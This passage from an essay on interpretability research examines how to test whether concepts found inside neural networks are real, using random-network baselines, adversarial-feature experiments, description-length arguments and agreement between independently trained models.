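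They drew 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each one, then read texts with certain words marked and judged whether the marked words activate the feature. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the control was close to chance. The smallest models showed a gap between trained and random. An earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear gap, so the problem seems to get worse with model size.

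One feature from an untrained model was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, equipment for practising medical tasks or Asics shoes. Others were active on "small", on "tasks" and on "Fest". This is probably because a random network scrambles the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for that word. A description such as "the word *trainers*" then predicts almost perfectly when the feature is active.

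Many of these high scores are accurate, because the features exist and a description can fit them. But the scores don't show that the network learned the features or does anything useful with them. A label score therefore gives some support to the content claim and almost none to the use claim. Predictive sufficiency is a better test here, because the random models predicted text very badly with or without the autoencoder, so there was no behaviour to recover.

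Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they counted how many different words activate each feature. In the trained model, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words, while in the random models they were still active on only one or a few. Some of the trained model's features were active on many words and also easy to describe, but the random models had hardly any such features. The researchers call this count a preliminary measure of how abstract a feature is. They also say their results don't show that autoencoders fail to capture what trained models have learned.

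A follow-up moved the randomness from the language model into the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used normal trained models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, but stopped parts of the autoencoder from learning. In one version the dictionary's directions stayed exactly where chance had put them. In another they could move a little, so long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The second version nearly matched a fully trained autoencoder on every standard test:

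| Test | Fully trained | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a known concept with a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the intervention test in the last row, researchers copy feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The nearly random dictionary passed this test, so passing it does not show that a dictionary's entries are the model's own variables either.

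"Near random" is a little misleading, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. That is a long way in a space with over 2,000 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to a right angle. The directions that could not move did noticeably worse, reconstructing 58% of the variance and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 in the editing test. The tests therefore detect learning but can't distinguish a little of it from a lot.

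Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations, each built from about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders reconstructed 71% of the variance. But three of the four designs found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the directions they found were among the most common. Autoencoders may therefore miss unfamiliar concepts, at least those that are rarely active.

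Some measures do separate trained autoencoders from random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares several on images of birds and everyday scenes. One measure hardly changed when the researchers replaced a trained autoencoder with an untrained one or with random activations. The measures that match features to concepts annotated in the images fell sharply, as they should. But these measures give a learned feature a high score only if it matches an annotated concept, so a learned feature that nobody annotated would score much like noise.

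### Images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on imperceptibly altered and relabelled images. The experiment shows, without a written description or a list of concepts, how well patterns that no person can see predict what is in an ordinary photograph.

They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. To push an image towards its new class t, they searched for a nearby image that a standard classifier C would put there:

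$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L_C(x', t)$$

L_C is the classifier's error when t is treated as the right answer, so the formula gives the version of the image that C most readily assigns to class t. The limit ε was 0.5, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values, so a change spread evenly across them would move each by less than 1% of its range.

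They chose the new labels at random in the first version, so what people can see in an image was unrelated to its label. In the second, they used a fixed rule that moved each class to the next one, so every picture of a cat was labelled "deer". A network that learned from these labels to recognise cats by their ears would call every cat in the test a deer, so relying on visible content would give worse results than guessing.

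| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret than those for Restricted ImageNet, because Restricted ImageNet groups its original classes unevenly, and well over half of those classes are dogs.

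The second version answers an objection to the first. Altering an image towards "cat" might add a faint but visible catlike trace, and Gabriel Goh found that a network could get a small amount of accuracy from such traces. With the fixed rule, the original visible content points strongly to the wrong class, so the 43.7% accuracy is much harder to explain without patterns that people can't see.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They used a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes to build new training images that kept only the features this classifier used. An ordinary network trained on those images classified 85.4% of normal photographs correctly, and 48.2% after an attacker made small changes to them (half the size of those above). The same kind of network trained on the original images classified only 4.5% of the changed photographs correctly. So the weakness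 to adversarial changes comes at least partly from patterns in the data, and researchers can remove many of those patterns without knowing what they are.

This is about as strong as predictive evidence gets for a feature that nobody can see, because the pattern helped a new network classify new photographs and no step relied on a person finding it meaningful. But the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so some of the patterns could be by-products of how the collection was made, such as the way its images were shrunk. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* lists such dataset artefacts as one possible kind of non-robust feature.

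Buckner's objection also covers artefacts that are not accidents of one collection. Besides lens flares, he mentions the Gibbs phenomenon, the ripples that appear next to a sharp edge when someone rebuilds a signal from a limited number of waves. The ripples are regular and can be used to predict where the edge is. They would appear in any new signal treated in the same way, so more data of the same kind would never reveal that they are artefacts. Scientists still regard them as an obstacle to understanding the signal. If the invisible patterns are like this, the classifier's success is real, but the concept describes how we make and process images and tells us little about cats.

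Buckner's point counts against the claim that the network has discovered something about the world, but such patterns can still help explain the network. If the network uses a lens flare to find the sun, a correct explanation has to mention the lens flare.

### Sex in the retina

The best-known scientific example of that further claim is in medicine. In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients and tested it on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 people. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, the network identified which was which 97% of the time. Eye doctors knew of no way to tell a patient's sex from such a photograph.

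Maps of the regions that most influenced the network's output highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula (the area responsible for sharp central vision). These are most of the landmarks in the picture, so the maps did little to narrow down which cue the network used.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Explainability, and the Scientific Method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) looked more systematically for differences between male and female eyes. They trained their own network, studied visualisations of what influenced it, and wrote down 14 possible differences. Nine appeared in a second set of images, and five of those held up in a third. In men, the blood vessels in the photographs had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points, and they covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men.

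They then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had previously done no better than chance or a group of non-experts. After the training, the ophthalmologists did much better.

The two later sets of images matter more here than the teaching, because with 14 guesses and only one set of images, a few guesses would probably have looked right by luck. But all five findings are about eyes, and none is established as the network's own cue. Although the researchers got the guesses by looking at the network, they tested them by comparing photographs of men with photographs of women, without using the network. The network might use all five differences, or something else that nobody guessed. The guesses also had to be things a person could notice and put into words, so this method could never find a cue like the ones in the altered CIFAR images.

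### Hidden variables in videos

In the retina example, people knew what the network was predicting but not how. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Discovery of Fundamental Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, went further and let a network choose its own variables for describing a physical system. They trained it to predict the next frames of a video from the previous ones, and forced all the information to pass through a short list of numbers. Then they estimated how many numbers are needed to describe the system and trained a second network to compress the list to that length.

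One of the systems was a double pendulum, a rod that swings from the end of another rod. Physicists describe its state with four numbers: the angle of each rod and the speed at which each angle is changing. From the video, the researchers estimated about 4.7 variables and settled on four. They also tried systems that have no standard set of variables, and got eight for a lava lamp, eight for an inflatable dancing figure like those outside car dealerships, and 24 for a fire.

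The four pendulum variables were enough to predict the video, but they were hard to name. Two corresponded loosely to the angles of the rods. The researchers compared the other two with speeds, energies and combinations of these, and found no good match.

Many other sets of four variables would carry the same information, so those two variables don't show that the network found new physics. If a position p and a speed v are enough to predict what a system does next, then so are p + v and p − v, because p and v can be recovered from them. The same is true of any other reversible scrambling, including ones far too complicated to write down. Training doesn't reward the network for picking the variables that people use. The experiment is therefore decent evidence of how many variables the pendulum has, and that these four carry the necessary information, but it can't show that each of the four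 stands for something on its own. To prefer one set over another, researchers need a further standard, such as simplicity.

### A marker for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026 Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Prima Mente, which builds AI models for biology, reported that they had used an interpretability method to find a new class of markers for Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente's model Pleiades analyzes the fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. According to the companies, the model's predictions of who had the disease relied heavily on the lengths of these fragments, which researchers had not been using to detect Alzheimer's. They reported that a simpler classifier based on fragment length also worked in an independent group of patients.

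Here the concept was familiar and only its connection with the disease was new. The concept is much easier to check than the pendulum's variables because any laboratory can measure the length of DNA fragments without using the model. The independent cohort is still essential, because storage time can affect the fragments in a blood sample. If most of the patients came from one clinic and most of the healthy volunteers from another, a difference in storage time could make fragment length predict the diagnosis even if it had nothing to do with the brain. The result comes from the companies that built and studied the model, so confirmation by other groups would make it much stronger.

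### Concepts and their correlates

The blood samples, the image collections and the question marks all raise the same problem. If two variables vary together in the data, both predict any third variable about equally well. No amount of extra data from the same source helps.

Suppose a hospital has two cameras, and photographs 90% of its female patients with camera A and 90% of its male patients with camera B. A network that has learned only to recognise the camera will get the sex of new patients at this hospital right 90% of the time. Another network, which uses a real difference in the blood vessels, will be right 80% of the time. At a second hospital, which photographs everybody with camera A, the camera network classifies every patient as female and is right about half the time, while the other network is still right 80% of the time.

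In a test on shifted data, researchers use data in which the suspected correlate and the concept no longer occur together, and see which one the predictions follow. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) did something similar for the retina in *Predicting Sex from Retinal Fundus Photographs Using Automated Deep Learning*. They trained a model on 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British research collection. It was right 86.5% of the time on other photographs from the collection, and 78.6% of the time on 252 photographs from an eye hospital. Accuracy clearly dropped but stayed far above chance, so the cue is unlikely to be only a quirk of how UK Biobank takes its pictures.

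Among the hospital's patients, the model was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of the macula. This suggests that the model uses a cue at the fovea. But disease may also make a photograph unusual in other ways, and the network may fail to detect a sound concept in unusual photographs. A failure on shifted data therefore does not prove that a concept is false.

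Researchers can also test descriptions of neurons on new kinds of data. OpenAI warned that its high-scoring descriptions might do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation. Ji and colleagues check each description on newly generated pictures of the concept. For one classifier, pictures of the concepts they described activated the right neuron 86% of the time on average, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. So many of the earlier descriptions fitted little beyond the images that had suggested them.

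Testing on shifted data can separate a concept from some of its correlates, but not from those that hold everywhere. For example, men's eyes are slightly longer than women's on average, which slightly changes the scale of a photograph of the retina. A network that predicted sex from this change in scale would do well at any hospital, and somebody would have to think of eye length before anyone could collect photographs that separate it from a difference in the retina itself. This is harder for an unfamiliar concept, because its closest correlates may be unfamiliar too. Testing on many sources of data helps, since some correlations that nobody had thought of won't hold in all of them. But people still choose the sources, and they usually choose ones that differ in ways they already know about.

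## Compression and description length

When two explanations fit the same data about equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Description length measures simplicity as the number of bits needed to state an explanation plus the number needed to correct its errors. This doesn't require anyone to find the explanation natural, so it looks promising as a test for unfamiliar concepts. But the number of bits depends on the language used to state the explanation, and languages tend to have short words for concepts their speakers already use.

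The statistician Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978. The principle is, broadly, that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of them (Grünwald and Roos, 2019, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*).

### Stating an explanation and correcting it

Suppose a network has given yes-or-no answers to 1,000 inputs, and somebody wants to send the answers to a colleague who has the inputs but not the network. Sending them one by one takes 1,000 bits. The sender can instead use a two-part code, which states a rule for predicting the answers and then lists the cases where the rule is wrong. If it is wrong on a share p of n answers, an efficient list takes about

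$$n\left[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right] \text{ bits}$$

Explanation A combines a few familiar properties of the input. Explanation B uses a concept the language has no word for, so the sender has to define it.

| | Bits to state | Bits to correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A, wrong on 5% of answers | 120 | 286 | 406 |
| B, wrong on 1% of answers | 500 | 81 | 581 |

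A wins, although it makes five times as many errors as B.

If the two people agreed on their language beforehand, savings of this size are very unlikely to be luck. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of answers but fewer than 2⁴⁰⁷ descriptions of 406 bits or less, so at most one sequence in 2⁵⁹³ has a description that short. B's saving is smaller but still far too large to be chance. Each explanation therefore describes a real regularity in the answers.

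Which rule gives the shorter total depends on the number of answers, because a rule takes the same number of bits to state however many answers it covers. If the error rates hold, B's total becomes shorter than A's at about 1,850 answers. At 10,000 answers, the totals are about 1,308 bits for B and 2,984 for A. A long definition can therefore shorten the total, but this is harder for a concept that matters only in rare cases. Pointing to one wrong answer among a million takes about 20 bits, so a concept that takes 500 bits to define has to remove at least 25 such errors before it shortens the total.

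### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used compression to argue about what exists. In one example, a program printed the same stripes with different amounts of noise, producing a set of pictures made of 900 black or white dots each. Copying a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If noise has flipped 1% of the dots, one can describe the stripes and then correct the exceptions with about 73 bits. At 25% the corrections take about 730 bits, and at 50% they take the full 900, so describing the stripes saves nothing.

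For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot copy. The website Geometry Matters stresses that this holds whether or not anybody can devise the description. Dennett was defending a mild realism about beliefs, but his criterion also suits concepts that no human holds, because it doesn't require anyone to notice the pattern. Finding a shorter description shows that there is a pattern, but failing to find one doesn't show that there isn't, since no general procedure can find the shortest description of arbitrary data.

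The criterion is also permissive. Dennett accepts that two people may see different patterns in the same data, with different amounts of noise, and that both patterns may be real. A and B could be such a pair. The philosopher James McAllister asks how we can tell which of the many patterns in a set of data is evidence of a phenomenon in the world. Similarly, a network's answers may follow a pattern that the network never computes, so a short description of the answers doesn't establish the use claim.

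Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter criterion: a system instantiates a pattern well only if a short program can compute the interpretation that maps the system to the pattern. This would count against the flexible maps Sutter and colleagues used to match an algorithm to untrained language models, because specifying all the maps' weights would normally take a great many bits.

### Charging a probe for what it memorises

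In machine learning, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) applied this kind of accounting to probes. A probe may score well because the activations contain a clear pattern, or because the probe has memorised the answers. To separate the two, Voita and Titov trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to predict each word's part of speech. They compared this with a control task that gave each word a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these random labels only by memorising them.

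| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Thousands of bits, real labels | Thousands of bits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

In layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random labels, but the description was much longer. The bits in the table include those needed to encode the probe's weights, and memorising a list takes many weights. Voita and Titov let training remove unneeded units from the probe's two hidden layers, which started with 1,000 units each. For the real labels, 33 and 49 units remained, compared with 214 and 137 for the random labels.

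They also tried an online code, which never sends the weights:

1. The sender transmits a small block of labels at full price.
2. Both sides train the same probe on that block.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to transmit a larger block more cheaply. A label to which the probe gave a 90% probability costs only 0.15 bits.
4. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat.

The total description length is small if the probe can learn the pattern from few examples. The two codes mostly agreed, and the results were stable when the researchers changed the probe. In layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random labels with eight of ten probe designs, while description length was shorter for the real labels with all ten.

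Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above layer 0, on seven language tasks, using two layers for each. The online code was shorter for the trained model in all 14 comparisons. The code that includes the probe's weights was shorter in 13. The exception was layer 2 on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing.

A short code is better evidence than high accuracy that a property is easy to read from the activations, but it doesn't show that the network uses the property. The method also requires labels in advance, so researchers have mostly used it to test categories such as nouns and verbs. Recent papers that use it include *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

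### Dictionaries scored in bits

Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat them as codes for sending activations. For each activation, the sender says which dictionary entries are active and how strongly. If K of D entries are active and each strength takes B bits, this costs at most about

$$K\,(B+\log_2 D) \text{ bits}$$

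With a GPT-2 dictionary of 25,000 entries, 65 of them active and 7 bits per strength, describing an activation takes 1,405 bits per token (a word or part of a word). Sending all 768 numbers of the activation at 7 bits each takes 5,376. A dictionary could also have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one entry is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this case, but they seem to have multiplied the 7 bits for the strength by log₂ D, the number of bits needed to identify one of D entries. The formula adds them, which gives about 2,006. The 25,000-entry dictionary still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin. It also loses some information, since it captures 93% of the variance.

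They then trained autoencoders of different sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those that reconstructed the images equally well. Entries in the smaller dictionaries looked like small fragments, and entries in the largest looked like whole digits. The dictionary with the shortest code had entries like pen strokes, which many digits can share. This is encouraging, but it is one simple case, and the evidence that the strokes are a good result is that people recognise them.

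Besides compression, Ayonrinde and colleagues require "independent additivity", meaning that a person can understand each entry without considering the others. They explicitly base this requirement on human limits, since people can't keep track of all the possible combinations. A concept that makes sense only in combination with others would fail it.

Compression can also favour entries that combine several concepts. Suppose two properties are each present in 10% of inputs. If they are independent, separate entries for them take about 0.94 bits per input, while three entries (for the first property alone, the second alone and both together) take about 0.95. If the properties occur together in 9% of inputs, separate entries still take 0.94 bits but the three entries take only 0.60, so the shorter code has an entry for the combination.

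In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) find the same tendency in a toy model where they know the true concepts. When concepts often occur together, the most efficient dictionary may merge them into one entry. Keeping one concept per entry then requires more active entries or produces larger errors. They count only active entries, not the bits needed to describe the dictionary. An entry that nobody recognises may therefore be a combination of familiar concepts, and a short code alone doesn't show that the entry represents a new concept.

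They also checked common interpretability scores against their theory, under which entries should become purer as the limit on an autoencoder's active entries or errors is loosened. On one family of Gemma autoencoders, the label score moved the other way in 89% of comparisons. This is only a weak additional reason to distrust label scores, because the theory describes the best possible autoencoder under each limit, and the trained ones may fall short of it.

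Description length can also test the assumption that a concept is a single direction. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups directions into blocks, so that a concept can have several dimensions. Specifying which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits, compared with about 319 for specifying which 40 of 4,000 separate directions are active. On the image model DINOv3, codes with blocks were shorter than codes with single directions, and blocks of two to four dimensions did best. When blocks were allowed up to 16 dimensions, they used about three on average. In InceptionV1, where earlier researchers had found separate detectors for curves at different angles, one block covered every angle.

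This comparison didn't require names for the blocks, but Fel and colleagues had to decide how much error to allow. They degraded DINOv3's activations until performance fell on classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth. Removing about 20% of the variance did little harm on the first two tasks, so they measured description length at that level of error. The missing 20% could include a variable that none of these tasks needs. Because people chose the tasks, the comparison still tests indirectly for familiarity.

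### Words that make an explanation short

In the example with 1,000 answers, suppose the language already has a 20-bit word for B's concept. Stating B now takes 20 bits, the corrections still take 81, and the total falls from 581 to 101. That is well below A's 406, although the network and its answers have not changed.

The same thing happens with the direction that may record either questions or question marks. A few characters of code can test for a final question mark, but a program that recognises questions would be long. In English, both descriptions are short. So whether the question mark counts as the simpler explanation depends on the language used to write the explanations.

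In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that this problem is hard to escape. Something is grue if it is green and first examined before some future time t, or if it is blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. "Green" seems simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions a time. But "green" would be the more complicated word in a language that starts with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green), because its speakers would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen.

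Goodman's solution was to prefer "entrenched" words, roughly those that people have often used in successful predictions. This rules out grue, but it also rules out any concept that nobody has held. Goodman's rule therefore tests for familiarity, and it would reject useful new concepts along with useless ones.

A mathematical theorem seems to offer a way out. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces the data x in a general-purpose programming language U. For any other such language V,

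$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c$$

where the constant c depends on the two languages but not on the data. It is roughly the length of a program that translates between them. In the example, the difference comes from the 480 bits it takes to define B's concept. With a million answers B saves over 200,000 bits, so 480 hardly matters. With 1,000 answers it decides the result. A translator between real programming languages may take thousands of bits, which is more than many explanations of a single concept.

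More data won't help choose between rival descriptions that make the same errors. "Green" and "grue" need the same corrections until time t, however many emeralds people examine, so the comparison depends entirely on the length of each description.

Some choices of language are still better than others. The sender and receiver have to fix the language before they see the answers, or the sender could invent a one-bit word for the whole list. Adding a new word can also save bits if the word is reused. Suppose B's concept is equally useful for a second set of 1,000 answers. The sender uses 581 bits for the first set, including the definition, and 101 for the second, or 682 in total. Using A both times takes 812. This saving gives researchers a reason to adopt an unfamiliar concept, regardless of how natural it seems.

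Cosma Shalizi, reviewing Dennett's essay collection *Brainchildren* in The Bactra Review, points to a different mathematical result that might help. He and James Crutchfield group past observations that lead to the same probabilities for the future, and prove that this way of representing a pattern is essentially unique. The groups depend on how one records the observations, though not on which concepts have short words, and a unique grouping may still have no short description.

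### A separate price for familiarity

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, make the cost of unfamiliarity explicit. They want to explain a network through its parts, and split the description length of such an explanation as follows:

$$L=\underbrace{L(\text{wiring})+\sum_i L(\text{part}_i)}_{\text{structural cost}}+\underbrace{L(\text{interpretation})}_{\text{cost of aligning parts with human concepts}}$$

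They call the structural cost objective and the interpretation cost subjective. The interpretation cost grows with the gap between what the parts do and the concepts the reader already has. If two parts are equally simple mathematically, the less familiar one has the higher interpretation cost.

Gauderis and colleagues' worked example is a small network that turns 64 input features into scores for two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or connection. Describing the network as one undivided part takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into parts reduces this to 1,824, and removing an unnecessary link between the animal and colour parts reduces it to 1,744. They say that these constants matter less than which description is shorter. But if each part or connection took 75 bits, the undivided description would be the shortest. The number of bits counted for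 structure doesn't refer to anyone's concepts, but it depends on the coding language.

Under their rule, a new division of the network gives a better explanation only if it saves at least as many structural bits as it adds in interpretation. If removing the link had saved 80 bits but left a part that took 100 more bits to interpret, the change would not have counted as an improvement. The rule is reasonable for choosing an explanation to give to a person, but not for testing whether an explanation is correct.

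Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures they expect people to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones, rather than measuring the interpretation cost for actual readers. If the code ranks structures by how easily people understand them, compression is guaranteed to improve the explanation. But the preference for what people find easy then affects the structural cost too, where it is harder to notice. For validation, it would be safer to choose a code without regard to readability and report the two costs separately.

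They also treat errors separately from the rest of the total, first requiring an explanation to be accurate enough and then preferring the one with the lowest total. In the example with 1,000 answers, a limit of 2% errors would exclude A and leave B, however long B's definition was. This protects an accurate but unfamiliar explanation better than a single total that includes errors.

### Using the network's own vocabulary

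One might avoid human words by using a dictionary of the network's own concepts. Naming an entry in a dictionary of 32,768 takes 15 bits. If one entry matches B's concept, describing B takes about as few bits as it did when B had its own word. Descriptions would then be short for concepts the network has, whether or not people share them.

This would be partly circular, because every entry in the dictionary would be simple by definition, including artefacts of the autoencoder. If we added a word for the network's whole computation, "the answers are whatever this network gives" would be a very short explanation with no errors. An entry's name also doesn't specify what the entry stands for, so it can't support a content claim. Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that we can understand a network purely in its own terms, because explanations always contain some human theory. Autoencoders with different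 built-in assumptions would produce different vocabularies for the same network.

A short name doesn't guarantee few errors, though, so the corrections are not circular. Researchers could fix the dictionary using one set of texts and count the bits needed to state it as part of the description length. They could then test whether it shortens descriptions of the network's behaviour on other texts by more than a random dictionary of the same size does. If it did, that would be evidence that its entries capture something stable in the network. They could also take the vocabulary from a second, separately trained network. The first network's concepts would then have short names only if the second network had them too.

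## Agreement between independently trained systems

A variable found in one network might be an accident of how that network, or the tool used to study it, was trained. That becomes less likely if researchers start again with different random numbers, different data or a different design and find the same variable. This test works even if nobody recognises the variable. Perrin reasoned the same way from the agreement among his many estimates of Avogadro's number. In both cases, methods that share a source of error can agree on a mistake.

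Agreement rules out different errors depending on what the researchers changed between the systems. Agreement between two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can show that a dictionary entry is not a fluke of one training run, but any oddity of the network would affect both. Two networks trained on the same photographs could both learn an artefact of the camera. A network trained on photographs and one trained on text share fewer sources of error.

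### How to measure agreement

We can't compare two networks' activations number by number. The fourth number in one network has no particular relation to the fourth number in the other, and the activations may differ in length.

If two dictionaries describe the same network, researchers can match their directions by pairing entries to maximize the average cosine similarity. They often count a pair as the same entry if its cosine is at least 0.7. Two random directions are almost never that close, so few matches occur by chance.

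For different networks, researchers can compare neighbourhoods. They give both networks the same n inputs and list, for each input i, the k other inputs with the closest activations. If N(i) is that list, the score is the average overlap:

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Suppose the three nearest neighbours of a cat photograph are a lion, a tiger and a dog in network A, and a tiger, a dog and a sofa in network B. The overlap for that photograph is 2/3.

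A third method translates one activation space into another. In model stitching, researchers run an input through the early layers of A, convert the activation with a learned map, and feed the result into the later layers of B. If the combined network works well, B's later layers can use what A computed. Researchers usually restrict the map to multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant, because an unrestricted map could perform the computation itself, like the flexible maps that matched an algorithm to untrained language models.

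In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect that a linear map could be enough. Suppose hidden variables z generate the data, and each network's activations are a linear function of them, so that y₁ = Az and y₂ = Bz. If A is invertible, then y₂ = BA⁻¹y₁, so one matrix translates between the networks. They argue that networks trained for classification do recover z in this linear form. But they assume that a definite set of variables generated the data, that all of them matter for the task, and that training reached the best possible solution. They admit that the first assumption is somewhat controversial.

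### One network, many autoencoders

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights. On Pythia 160M, with 32,768 entries in each dictionary, two autoencoders shared 42% of their entries. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries in each, two autoencoders shared 30%. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in any one appeared in none of the others.

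Earlier studies found more agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to the seed, and Paulo and Belrose cite earlier findings that GPT-2 dictionaries shared over 90% of their entries. Those dictionaries were smaller, and the autoencoders used an older design that Paulo and Belrose also found more stable. In their own experiments, larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

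Some entries found in only one autoencoder had convincing labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its counterpart in the second autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and a quite different label.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. On average, an entry from one autoencoder reappeared in about 75% of the others. Many entries reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The 75% figure is not directly comparable with 42%, because the model and dictionary size were different and the matching rule was looser.

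The unstable entries mattered little on their own. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones, to make up for their being active less often, and still did less damage to the model's predictions. Yet the unstable entries as a group covered much the same region of activation space in every run. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one dictionary contains

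(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1)

and another contains

(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔).

No cosine between entries in the two dictionaries is above 0.67, so the 0.7 rule finds no matches, but both dictionaries span the same three-dimensional space. This evidence supports an existence claim about the space but not about any one direction in it. If an unfamiliar concept takes up several dimensions, researchers who only check whether single entries reappear could dismiss it as noise.

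Autoencoders can also agree on a concept that the network does not store as a unit, because all autoencoders of one design are trained to keep few entries active. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, so that "blue square" needs only one active entry instead of two. Every large autoencoder could therefore have a "blue square" entry even if the network stores colour and shape separately.

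Leask and colleagues tested whether real dictionaries are complete and whether their entries are indivisible. When they added entries from a larger GPT-2 dictionary to a smaller one, those without a close counterpart in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary, and it split an "Einstein" entry into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". An entry that reappears in every run may therefore still be a combination of simpler parts.

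### Do different networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on more tasks had activations more similar to each other. They then gave image networks 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, gave language models the captions, and measured how much each picture's ten nearest neighbours overlapped with its caption's. The overlap was higher for better language models, but it only reached 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong agreement.

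Their explanation is partly that fewer solutions remain as a network has to do more tasks, and that large networks tend towards the simplest of these. They also prove convergence for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. Some training methods make the dot product of two activations reflect how much more often two events a and b occur close together than chance would predict:

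$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

The events occur together equally often whether they are recorded in images or in text, so an image network and a language model would learn the same similarities between them. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't strictly cover such captions.

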